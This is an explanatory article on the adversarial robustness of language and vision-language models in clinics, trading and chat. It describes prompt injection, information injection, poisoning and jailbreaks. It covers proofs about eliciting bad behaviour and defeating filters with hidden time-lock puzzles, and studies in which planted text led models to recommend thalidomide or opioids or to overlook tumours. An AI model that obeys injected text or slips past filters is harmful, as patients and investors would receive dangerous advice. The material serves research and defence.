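# Adversarial robustness of generative models in healthcare, finance and conversational systems

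## What it means for a generative model to be fragile

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps behaving correctly when someone has chosen or altered its input to make it fail. Researchers first demonstrated such failures in image recognition, where changes too slight for a person to notice could make a program mislabel a picture. They have since become a practical concern for generative models, which produce text, images or actions from an input. Most widely used generative models are large language models, and many of these also read images. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models can draft clinical notes and help emergency departments sort patients. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Robinhood and other brokers now let customers connect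 a model to an account and leave it to trade. People also use chatbots for company or advice, sometimes over months.

Robustness in the full sense also covers *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model receives in training or testing and those it receives in use, which can occur without an attacker. A model is fragile if it does well in tests but fails when its input changes in a way that a competent professional would handle easily, whether the change comes from an attacker or from a patient's spelling mistakes.

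### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers first train the model on huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and then on examples of good replies and on people's preferences between replies. This second stage makes a helpful answer the likely continuation of a question.

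Suppose a clinic offers its patients a chatbot built on such a model. In a set of standing instructions called the system prompt, the developer tells the chatbot to answer from the clinic's guidelines, send anyone with signs of an emergency to emergency care, and disclose only the patient's own records. A patient writes that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Software finds the warfarin guideline in the clinic's library and gives it to the model with her question, a step called retrieval-augmented generation. The right answer is that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and that she should not combine them without asking a clinician.

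The system prompt, the guideline and the patient's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part begins and what role it has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, assigns a level of authority to each role. The company's rules outrank the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it. The chatbot should therefore use the guideline as information and never follow instructions in it. OpenAI trains its models toward this scheme but acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully meet it.

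Nothing in a standard model enforces the ranking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can write a database query so that the engine never runs a customer's entry as a command. A language model has no equivalent protection because it only predicts the next token from the text so far, and David C concludes that developers may never eliminate this weakness completely. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise attributes many of the security weaknesses in these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

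Some experimental evidence supports this diagnosis. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out that a standard model represents a word by the same initial list of numbers whether it appears in an instruction or in a document, so the model has to infer the word's role from context. They applied a fixed rotation to the numbers for every token of data, then trained the altered models on ordinary examples with no attacks. Averaged over versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Mistral 7B, the success rate of instructions planted in data fell from 45.6% to 28.1% on one benchmark. The missing boundary between instructions and data therefore accounts for part of the weakness, but much of it remained after the change.

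### Where failures enter the clinic's chatbot

A clinic might test its chatbot on questions that doctors wrote in full sentences. A patient on warfarin might then ask about her knee in a mix of two languages, misspell the drug's name and mention in passing that her stools have turned black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. If the chatbot answers only the question about her knee, distribution shift has caused it to miss an emergency. More training narrows such gaps but doesn't close them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that real use includes a long tail of situations that appear only at scale, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. Goh and colleagues advise hospitals to test a model on the mix of cases that the relevant department sees.

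An *adversarial input* is one that someone has chosen or altered to make the model fail. Some writers, including Goh and colleagues, use the term only for small, disguised changes to wording or pixels, but a broader sense that covers anything from a doctored image to a forged document is also common. Adversarial inputs are not sharply distinct from distribution shift. NIST describes attacks that move a request outside the range that safety training covered while keeping it within what the model can interpret, so the attacker is deliberately seeking a distribution shift.

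*Prompt injection* is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its source has no authority to give one. It is direct when a user types it, for example to override the system prompt and see another patient's record. It is indirect when it arrives inside a document, web page or image. If the clinic's library imports outside guidelines, an instruction to the model hidden in one of them could change the advice that every later patient receives. The patient who asks about ibuprofen would then be a victim of the attack despite having asked an ordinary question. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks a person into acting for someone else. Early chatbots gave attackers little opportunity for indirect injection because only the user and the model contributed to the conversation.

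A forged guideline can do as much damage without containing any instruction. If it falsely states that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin and the chatbot repeats this, the chatbot has still followed the developer's instruction to answer from the guidelines. False content that a model accepts as evidence is called *information injection*. A filter that looks for hidden commands will miss it because there are none to find. Wang and Saxena, who describe information injection as a distinct threat, limit the term to falsehoods that an attacker posts on open channels such as social media, and they class tampering with a curated library separately. The distinction hardly matters to the patient, so the wider definition used here covers both.

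*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when someone plants false or harmful material in data that developers will later use to train a model, perhaps on web pages they collect in bulk. If the clinic's chatbot then gives bad advice about warfarin, there may be nothing wrong with the system prompt, the guideline or the question, so inspecting the conversation would not reveal the cause. Standard tests may not reveal it either, since Goh and colleagues report that poisoned models have scored about as well as clean ones on common medical benchmarks.

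In *jailbreaking*, the user is the attacker. A person might present a request as fiction to get dosing advice that the chatbot should refuse to give. Jailbreaking overlaps with direct prompt injection, and NIST treats both as attacks by the system's primary user, but a jailbreak specifically aims to obtain forbidden output. The user may also be the person at risk, as when someone in despair asks about an overdose, so a clinic cannot dismiss jailbreaks as the user's own fault.

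Fragility has greater consequences when the model is an *agent*, which means that software connects it to tools and carries out the actions it selects. A chatbot that can only write may give a patient bad advice about a drug, but one that can also edit her medication list can put the error into her record, where the next doctor will rely on it. Each tool also returns its results to the same stream of text that holds the model's instructions, which gives attackers another way to manipulate it.

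### Threat models and success rates

Whether an attack on the clinic is plausible depends on who the attacker is. A *threat model* describes what an attacker can see, what they can change and what they want. NIST sorts attackers' aims into disrupting a service, corrupting its output, extracting private information and unlocking prohibited uses. It sorts their means by whether they control the training data, the model itself, the documents the model will read, or only the queries sent to it. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's inner workings, and in a black-box attack they know almost nothing about the model. An *adaptive attacker* knows what defence is in place and adjusts to it, which tests the defence harder than a fixed list of old attacks does.

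Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who has a public account on a platform such as X but doesn't know the trading agent's model or instructions, can't access its code, and doesn't have the money to move the market. The attack requires only that the agent read what the attacker posts. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, assume an attacker with more access, who can reach a medical image or a user's message before the model receives it, for example at an outside imaging centre.

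Such experiments usually measure the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the attacker's chosen outcome occurs. Researchers define that outcome differently, so two rates may not be comparable. In the oncology study, GPT-4o overlooked the tumour in 22% of queries with unaltered inputs and in 89% of those with hidden instructions. Clusmann and colleagues report the difference, 67%, as the success rate, so that it includes only the errors the attack added. Wang and Saxena count a success whenever the agent's trade, or the number of shares in it, differs from what the agent decides without the false content. Buying 90 shares instead of 100 therefore counts the same as selling everything. If the false content supports a trade the agent was already going to make, the attack counts as a failure, even if the trade is a bad one. Neither definition measures harm or the likelihood of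 an attack, which any estimate of risk in use also needs.

### What raises the stakes

An error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations would be alarming in prescriptions. Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act lists the criteria the European Commission must weigh when deciding whether to add a use of AI to the law's high-risk category. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these criteria include the intensity of the harm, how many people it could affect, whether they can realistically opt out, whether their age, knowledge or circumstances make them vulnerable, and how easily anyone can correct or reverse the outcome.

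Speed can also make a generative model fragile. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had lost an estimated $136 billion, according to figures Wang and Saxena cite. A human trader had those minutes to doubt the story, but an agent that trades without human approval may place its order before anyone has checked the report.

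When many users rely on one model, a single weakness can cause many failures at once. If a thousand clinics use the same chatbot and it gets a question wrong in one, it will probably get it wrong in all of them, whereas a thousand doctors would make different mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents sharing a base model can all fail on one unusual input and look reliable because they agree. Asking a second model is of limited help because different models tend to make the same mistakes, and more so when they are large or come from the same company, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of trading agents, also finds that stronger models make more similar errors, but it finds no such effect of sharing a provider. Two highly capable models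 from rival companies were more alike in their errors than two weak ones from the same company.

In medicine, the most obvious harm is a wrong drug or dose. A missed emergency is harder to detect, because the conversation seems pleasant and the patient who stays home does not complain. A leaked record is also irreversible, because a clinic cannot take back a diagnosis that a stranger has read.

The most immediate financial harm is a bad trade, which costs the customer money and may enrich whoever planted the story behind it. Hidden risk takes longer to notice. If a model recommends a portfolio without mentioning that it depends on borrowed money or on one industry, the advice looks sound until prices fall. Correlated selling also hurts people who never used a model, because when many agents read the same feed and react alike, their sales push the price down for everybody. A precedent from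 before language models is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

Conversational systems can cause harm because users trust them. If a user has begun to believe that his neighbours are spying on him, a chatbot may agree with him for weeks and strengthen the delusion. A person in a suicidal crisis may get a cheerful reply that ignores her hints or, worse, the harmful information she asked for. More mundane harm comes from false promises that users act on. A customer-service chatbot may offer a refund that the company does not give, or a companion chatbot may promise a teenager secrecy that the operator never guaranteed.

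### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of study can establish how dangerous the clinic's chatbot is, because each method researchers have used can answer only some of the relevant questions. A researcher who plants a forged guideline can learn whether the model repeats it, but not how often anyone would forge one, whether the patient would take the ibuprofen, or whether a pharmacist would stop her. Having a *safeguard*, meaning anything in or around the model that should prevent or limit harm, also doesn't prove that the safeguard works.

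| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Theory | Under stated assumptions, which failures can no amount of training remove? |
| Attack experiments | Can an attacker with a given kind of access cause a given failure in a named model? |
| Simulations | What could happen when many agents interact, if the simulated market resembles a real one? |
| Tests with ordinary inputs | How far does performance fall when the wording, the mix of cases or the length of a conversation changes? |
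| Randomised studies with people | Do patients or physicians decide better or worse with the model than without it? |
| Measurements of live systems | How often do detectable attacks and failures occur in actual use? |
| Case reports and lawsuits | What may already have gone wrong, and through what chain of events? |
| Tests of safeguards | How much harm does a protection prevent, and does it hold against an adaptive attacker? |

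## What theory says about why these models can be fooled

Researchers can prove that some failures will persist however much a model is trained, but only if they define exactly what counts as a failure and what the attacker may change. Those who study image classifiers have had workable definitions of both for years, but there is no agreed definition of either for open-ended conversation, which limits what anyone can prove about a clinic's chatbot.

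### Worst-case loss

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to keep its average loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each input with the worst loss an attacker could cause there. For an input x with correct answer y, the attacker may add any change δ from an allowed set S. The developer then looks for the θ that minimises

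E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over inputs. If this quantity is close to zero, almost no input can be altered within S so as to fool the model. The guarantee ends at the edge of S. For images, Mądry and colleagues let S contain every change that moves each pixel by at most a small amount, so that the picture looks the same to a person. Robustness was hard to achieve even then. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best models classified 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of the small colour photographs in a standard set called CIFAR10.

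Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in pixels. Adding one zero to "5 mg" multiplies a dose by ten, while a patient can rewrite her whole question without changing its meaning. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) describes how early researchers relied instead on rules of thumb, such as flipping a character or substituting a synonym.

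Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the formula itself is hard to apply to chatbots. An attack on an image classifier counts only if the altered picture still shows the same thing, because otherwise the new label may be correct. A chatbot should refuse to help with an overdose whatever the user types, so an attacker can use any text and doesn't have to stay close to an original input. The formula also needs a loss, which is hard to define for a chatbot because harm depends on context and judgement. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a formal framework for text, but researchers who use it must first specify the admissible attacks and the undesirable outputs themselves.

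### Accuracy against robustness

Even where the definition works, making a model robust may reduce its accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial task in which a classifier must predict a label of +1 or −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

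Suppose an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This shift is tiny compared with each feature's normal variation, but it moves the mean of the average to −0.03 times the label, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If a classifier errs on a share e of unaltered examples, its accuracy under attack is at most 19e, where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered examples can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness lies in the task itself. Classifiers trained separately in the usual way also rely on the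 same weak features, so one shift fools them all. Tsipras and colleagues suggest this may be why attacks built for one model often work on another.

Real tasks may not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that pictures of different classes in standard image collections are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. It concludes that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects to the attack, using a version of the task with one strong and one weak feature. If the strong feature already points to the wrong label, the attack makes the weak one point there too. The altered example is then more typical of the other class, so it is odd to call the classifier's answer a failure.

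A newer proof applies directly to language models. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) treats a model as an "analytic" function, a very smooth function whose values on any small region determine its values everywhere. If ideal behaviour on harmful requests and ideal behaviour on harmless ones follow different functions of this kind, no single model can match both exactly, though the proof does not rule out a model that comes very close to both. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that safety training sometimes reduces usefulness and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that the loss is unavoidable.

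### When patients differ from the test set

Distribution shift has its own theory. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers and moves from a source population to a target population. In the clinic, the classifier might decide whether a message describes an emergency. The source would be test questions that doctors wrote, and the target would be messages from patients. With high probability,

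target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Source error | The share of mistakes on the doctors' questions |
| Divergence | How differently the two populations look to the available classifiers. For any two classifiers, compare how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such gap, here as estimated from samples |
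| Sampling term | 4√[(2d log 2m′ + log 2/q) / m′], an allowance for estimating the divergence from m′ messages of each kind. The number d measures how flexible the classifiers are, and q is the accepted chance that the bound fails |
| λ | The lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single available classifier could achieve |

The clinic can estimate the divergence without knowing any correct answers by training a second classifier to tell doctors' questions from patients' messages. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger the divergence. λ is harder to estimate because calculating it requires correct answers for the patients' messages, which the clinic lacks. λ is large when no single classifier can do well on both the test questions and the patients' messages. This could happen if a vague phrase such as "feeling funny" is harmless in the test questions but often means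 a stroke among the clinic's elderly patients.

If the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 15% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 20% plus the sampling term, though it could be far lower. The sampling term alone can make the bound useless. It is 68% when d is only 1,000, q is 5% and there are a million messages of each kind. Large language models are far more flexible than that, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical bounds for them are often uninformative because they allow an error above 100%.

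*A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (2025) adds that bounds of this type assume some overlap between training inputs and those in use. Without overlap, the divergence can reach its maximum of 2, and the formula then no longer limits the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the purpose of such theory as making assumptions explicit, and gives the example of a medical model moving between hospitals. For a clinic, the useful questions behind the formula are how much its patients' messages differ from the training inputs and whether the same words still call for the same answer.

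### Eliciting rare behaviour

Safety training makes harmful replies less likely. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether making them very unlikely is enough. They describe a model's output as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

in which P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one and α the small initial weight of the bad one. They assume that P₋ behaves badly on average after any prompt, and that its sentences are distinguishable from those of P₊ by at least an amount β. A prompt made of sentences typical of P₋ then works like evidence. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by roughly e^β, until the whole model behaves like its bad component. To get within a margin ε of that component's behaviour, the attacker needs a prompt of

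(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log 1/α is 20 and β is 5, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 500 million, yet five sentences are enough for a margin of 0.1. Training that made the bad component a thousand times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, prompts typical of disagreeable behaviour shifted the model after about three sentences, close to the prediction. An attack through conversation takes more adversarial text, because each well-behaved reply makes the bad component less likely again. A protective system prompt also lengthens the attack, in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

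Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the model before safety training. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

Wolf and colleagues' abstract applies the result to any behaviour with a non-zero probability. That condition excludes almost nothing, since a standard language model gives every token some probability. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the bad component stays bad and distinguishable whatever the prompt. Nobody has extracted such a component from a real model, and Wolf and colleagues substituted one they had trained separately. The theorem also concerns a model on its own, with no filter or human check.

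### Safety training near the start of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer a more specific explanation of why safety training is easy to undo. They gave 330 harmful requests to versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with and without safety training. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases. When they forced the Llama model without safety training to begin with a refusal, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore appear successful after changing little more than the opening of a reply.

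The two trained models fit this account. Their next-token probabilities for a harmful reply differed from those of the untrained models mainly in the first few positions. An attacker who can write the opening of the reply, as anyone running a downloaded model can, skips the part that training changed most. In these tests, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening grew longer. An attacker can also train the model further. Six update steps on 100 harmful examples raised the trained Llama model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%.

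In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), Lyu, Cai and colleagues try to prove why safety training mainly affects the start of a reply. They assume that, once a reply is under way, the model before safety training gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε. The sensitivity of later tokens to training is then at most a constant times √(2ε), so training hardly alters them when ε is tiny. Real models do not satisfy this assumption. In tests on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Lyu and colleagues treat probabilities around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, but at 0.5, √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound no longer implies that later changes are small. The explanation is plausible, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar one, but the theorem does not establish it for these models. Lyu and colleagues also found that a short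 harmful passage inserted after a long stretch of refusal could still redirect the reply, so protecting a longer opening would not be enough.

The weakness persisted in newer models. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, report that starting a reply with 25 tokens of harmful text cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer openings but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning in writing before answering makes models safer, using Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A simple classifier predicted whether each model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Turning reasoning on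 changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision is not a fault when a request is clear-cut, but no model reduced both harmful compliance and needless refusals when reasoning was on.

These results do not make shallowness inevitable. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect harmful replies from the models' internal states with over 99.5% accuracy, even deep into a reply that the model was continuing to write. The internal states therefore contained information about harm that did not control the output. Some newer training methods also affect more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between tokens 20 and 100, and *SAVeR²* (2026) reports changes that last through the reasoning and the final answer.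 *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

### The limits of filters

An operator who cannot trust the model may add a filter to block dangerous prompts or dangerous replies. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter can do this. Their main theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that innocent prompts are varied, and that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message behind a calculation that takes a fixed number of steps in sequence, however many computers the solver has. In the usual version, the solver must square a number repeatedly, while the sender knows a secret that gives a shortcut.

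Ball and colleagues hide a harmful request in such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it and cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one without the solution. A second theorem covers filters on replies and holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

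Ball and colleagues designed a model to search for hidden puzzles and obey them, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem on replies also needs an invented standard of harm, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that this standard counts even replies to innocent prompts as harmful. Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed to be of only theoretical interest.

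That is a fair warning, but their conclusion that external filters cannot make a model safe goes further than the proofs. A filter might stop nearly every attack that people try on a chatbot and still fail on the one constructed in the proofs. The theorems also don't rule out monitors that read a model's internal states, as the classifier of Zhang and colleagues does. Information injection poses a simpler problem for filters, because a false news item can read exactly like a true one.

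Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for such a limit in practice. They placed filters around downloadable and hosted models and gave the filters more and more attempts to find a safe reply. The rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero. This is weak support for a fundamental limit, because the filters and the scoring of harm relied largely on keywords, and better tools might have pushed the rate lower. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses Gödel's theorem, which implies that any formal checker misses some truths, to argue for a limit. Even if the analogy holds, it does not show whether the cases a guardrail misses are common or dangerous.

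### Certified guarantees

Attack experiments can show only that particular attacks failed. A *certified guarantee* is a proof that no change within a stated range will alter the model's answer to a given input. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the most scalable method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for images in 2019. Software adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the model's most common answer. If the majority is large enough, the answer must stay the same for every picture within a calculable distance of the original.

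*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends randomized smoothing to models that take images as input and generate text. The extended method first sorts possible replies into classes, so its guarantee depends on how it sorts them. Standard smoothing needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input, far too many for routine use with a large model, so the paper studies how to use fewer.

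Words do not admit small amounts of continuous noise, so methods for text change characters instead. SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses, makes N randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the results. If each copy has a probability a of defeating the attack, the chance that at least half of them do so is

Σ from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of (N choose t) aᵗ(1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

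With ten copies, the defence holds 99.4% of the time when *a* is 0.8 and 3% of the time when *a* is 0.2. The certificate assumes that the attack is a string of characters that stops working once a few of them change. A persuasive request in plain English usually still works after a few typing errors, so the assumption fails for the attacks that are easiest for people to write.

Even a valid certificate covers little of what could go wrong in a clinic. It may show that slight changes to the pixels of a scan cannot alter the model's answer, but it does not protect against someone substituting another patient's scan or forging a guideline that the model uses. A stable answer can also be wrong. Rando and colleagues think principled defences for language models are unlikely until harm and the space of attacks are formally defined.

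### What theory leaves open

None of these results gives the rate at which a model fails in use. A chatbot that fails on one question in ten and one that fails on one in ten million could both satisfy the same impossibility theorem. Wolf and colleagues prove that a harmful prompt exists and show that many such prompts work, but they draw those prompts from the bad component, and patients do not write that way. Ben-David and colleagues give an upper bound on error that may be far above the true error. Ball and colleagues prove their result for a model of their own design. Applying the formulas to a live system would require values that are unknown, such as α for a current chatbot or λ for a clinic's patients.

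## Attack experiments on medical models

Attack experiments measure how often specific models fail, which theory cannot do, but the rates are easy to misread because the attacks require different levels of access. A success rate above 90% may come from an experiment that assumes the attacker already controls the patient's browser, while an attack with a much smaller effect may require only an advertising budget.

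### Tampering with a patient's message

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested three small, cheap models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) in 216 conversations with a scripted patient. The patient described a complaint, asked for treatment and then asked whether the treatment was safe. The model responded in turn with an assessment, a recommendation and follow-up advice. Each model went through 12 scenarios six times, three times unaltered and three times with hidden text that software added to the request for treatment before the model received it.

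In the milder scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to recommend red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure. In the worst ones, the attacker wanted it to recommend oxycodone, a strong opioid, for a tension headache, or thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. For these, the added text included invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts attributed to reputable sources. The attack therefore combined prompt injection with information injection, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

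The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 conversations without an attack. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, including more than 80% of those with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and 39% of those with Claude. For opioids, some of this persistence was unrelated to the attack, since the models repeated mildly inappropriate advice in 10 of 36 conversations without the added text, compared with 18 of 36 with it.

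These totals are consistent, but the paper's breakdown by harm level does not match its list of scenarios. The list has four high-harm and five extremely high-harm scenarios, which at nine attacks each makes 36 and 45 attacks, but the results section reverses these numbers. Claude's six refusals, three over thalidomide and three over opioids for coughs and flu, suggest that the two rows were swapped. If so, the abstract's 91.7% success rate for extremely harmful advice should be 93.3%. The breakdown by type of drug does not match the list either, so only the totals are worth citing.

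In October 2025, Lee and colleagues also tested three flagship models, using only the thalidomide scenario and five attacked conversations per model, with the hidden text now at the start of the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five conversations, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. None of the models recommended it without the attack. In the one attacked conversation where Claude did not recommend thalidomide, it first incorporated the injected content and then corrected itself. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with any true success rate above about 48%, so this test shows that the attack can work on stronger models but provides little information about how often it does.

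The attacker in these experiments needs extensive access. Lee and colleagues assume a malicious browser extension, a compromised plug-in or other software that sits between the patient and the model, yet they write that prompt injection requires "no privileged access", which is hard to reconcile with that threat model. Code that can rewrite what a patient sends can often also rewrite what she reads, in which case the attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model. Manipulating it still helps the attacker because the model will adapt the false information to whatever the patient asks next.

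Also, the added text was part of the user's message, which has more authority than a retrieved guideline. The 94.4% figure therefore does not apply to forged guidelines in a clinic's library, and a clinic worried about those would need a separate test.

### False text in scans and surgical video

Clusmann and colleagues used 18 images in their oncology experiments, each showing a visually obvious, laboratory-confirmed cancer. The images were CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and stained tissue slides. In 594 attacks, they gave four models hidden instructions to overlook the tumour. The share of tumours missed rose most for GPT-4o. It rose from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core.

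Some of the instructions were faint text in the image that a busy doctor would probably not notice. This text worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well against the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% of tumours with faint text, fewer than it missed in untouched images, which shows how noisy results from 18 images can be.

Clusmann and colleagues also tested two defenses, separately and together. They told the models to answer ethically, and they had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the first answer. Neither defense helped Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instruction reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second copy probably failed because it read the same tampered image and had the same weakness.

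Every image contained a tumour, so the experiment could measure missed cancers but not false alarms. Even without an attack, the miss rates for obvious tumours were between 17% and 41%, which is too high for a model to read scans alone.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) extended this work to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They collected 100 short clips of keyhole surgery and colonoscopy and asked models whether, for example, a sponge or needle remained in the abdomen, a polyp was visible or the patient was bleeding. The attacker either added a false statement to the question or placed false text over the picture. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments in February 2026 on models that were ten months to two years old, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose tested version dated from June 2025.

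| Model | Correct without attack | False text in the first frame only | False text in every frame | False statement in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 22% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 50% | 45% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 24% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL-32B | 70% | 39% | 16% | 21% |

Most clips had 750 frames (30 seconds at 25 frames per second), and altering a single frame reduced Qwen's performance by 31 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most robust, and its output occasionally included a warning that the overlay was inconsistent with the video.

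Zhang and colleagues call all of this prompt injection, but the text over the picture was information injection in the sense used here, because it reported a false finding and contained no instruction. It imitated the status display of another detection system. Training a model to ignore commands would not protect it here, because the overlay looks like ordinary equipment output, which is usually accurate in an operating theatre. The model goes wrong by relying on the reading instead of the visible blood.

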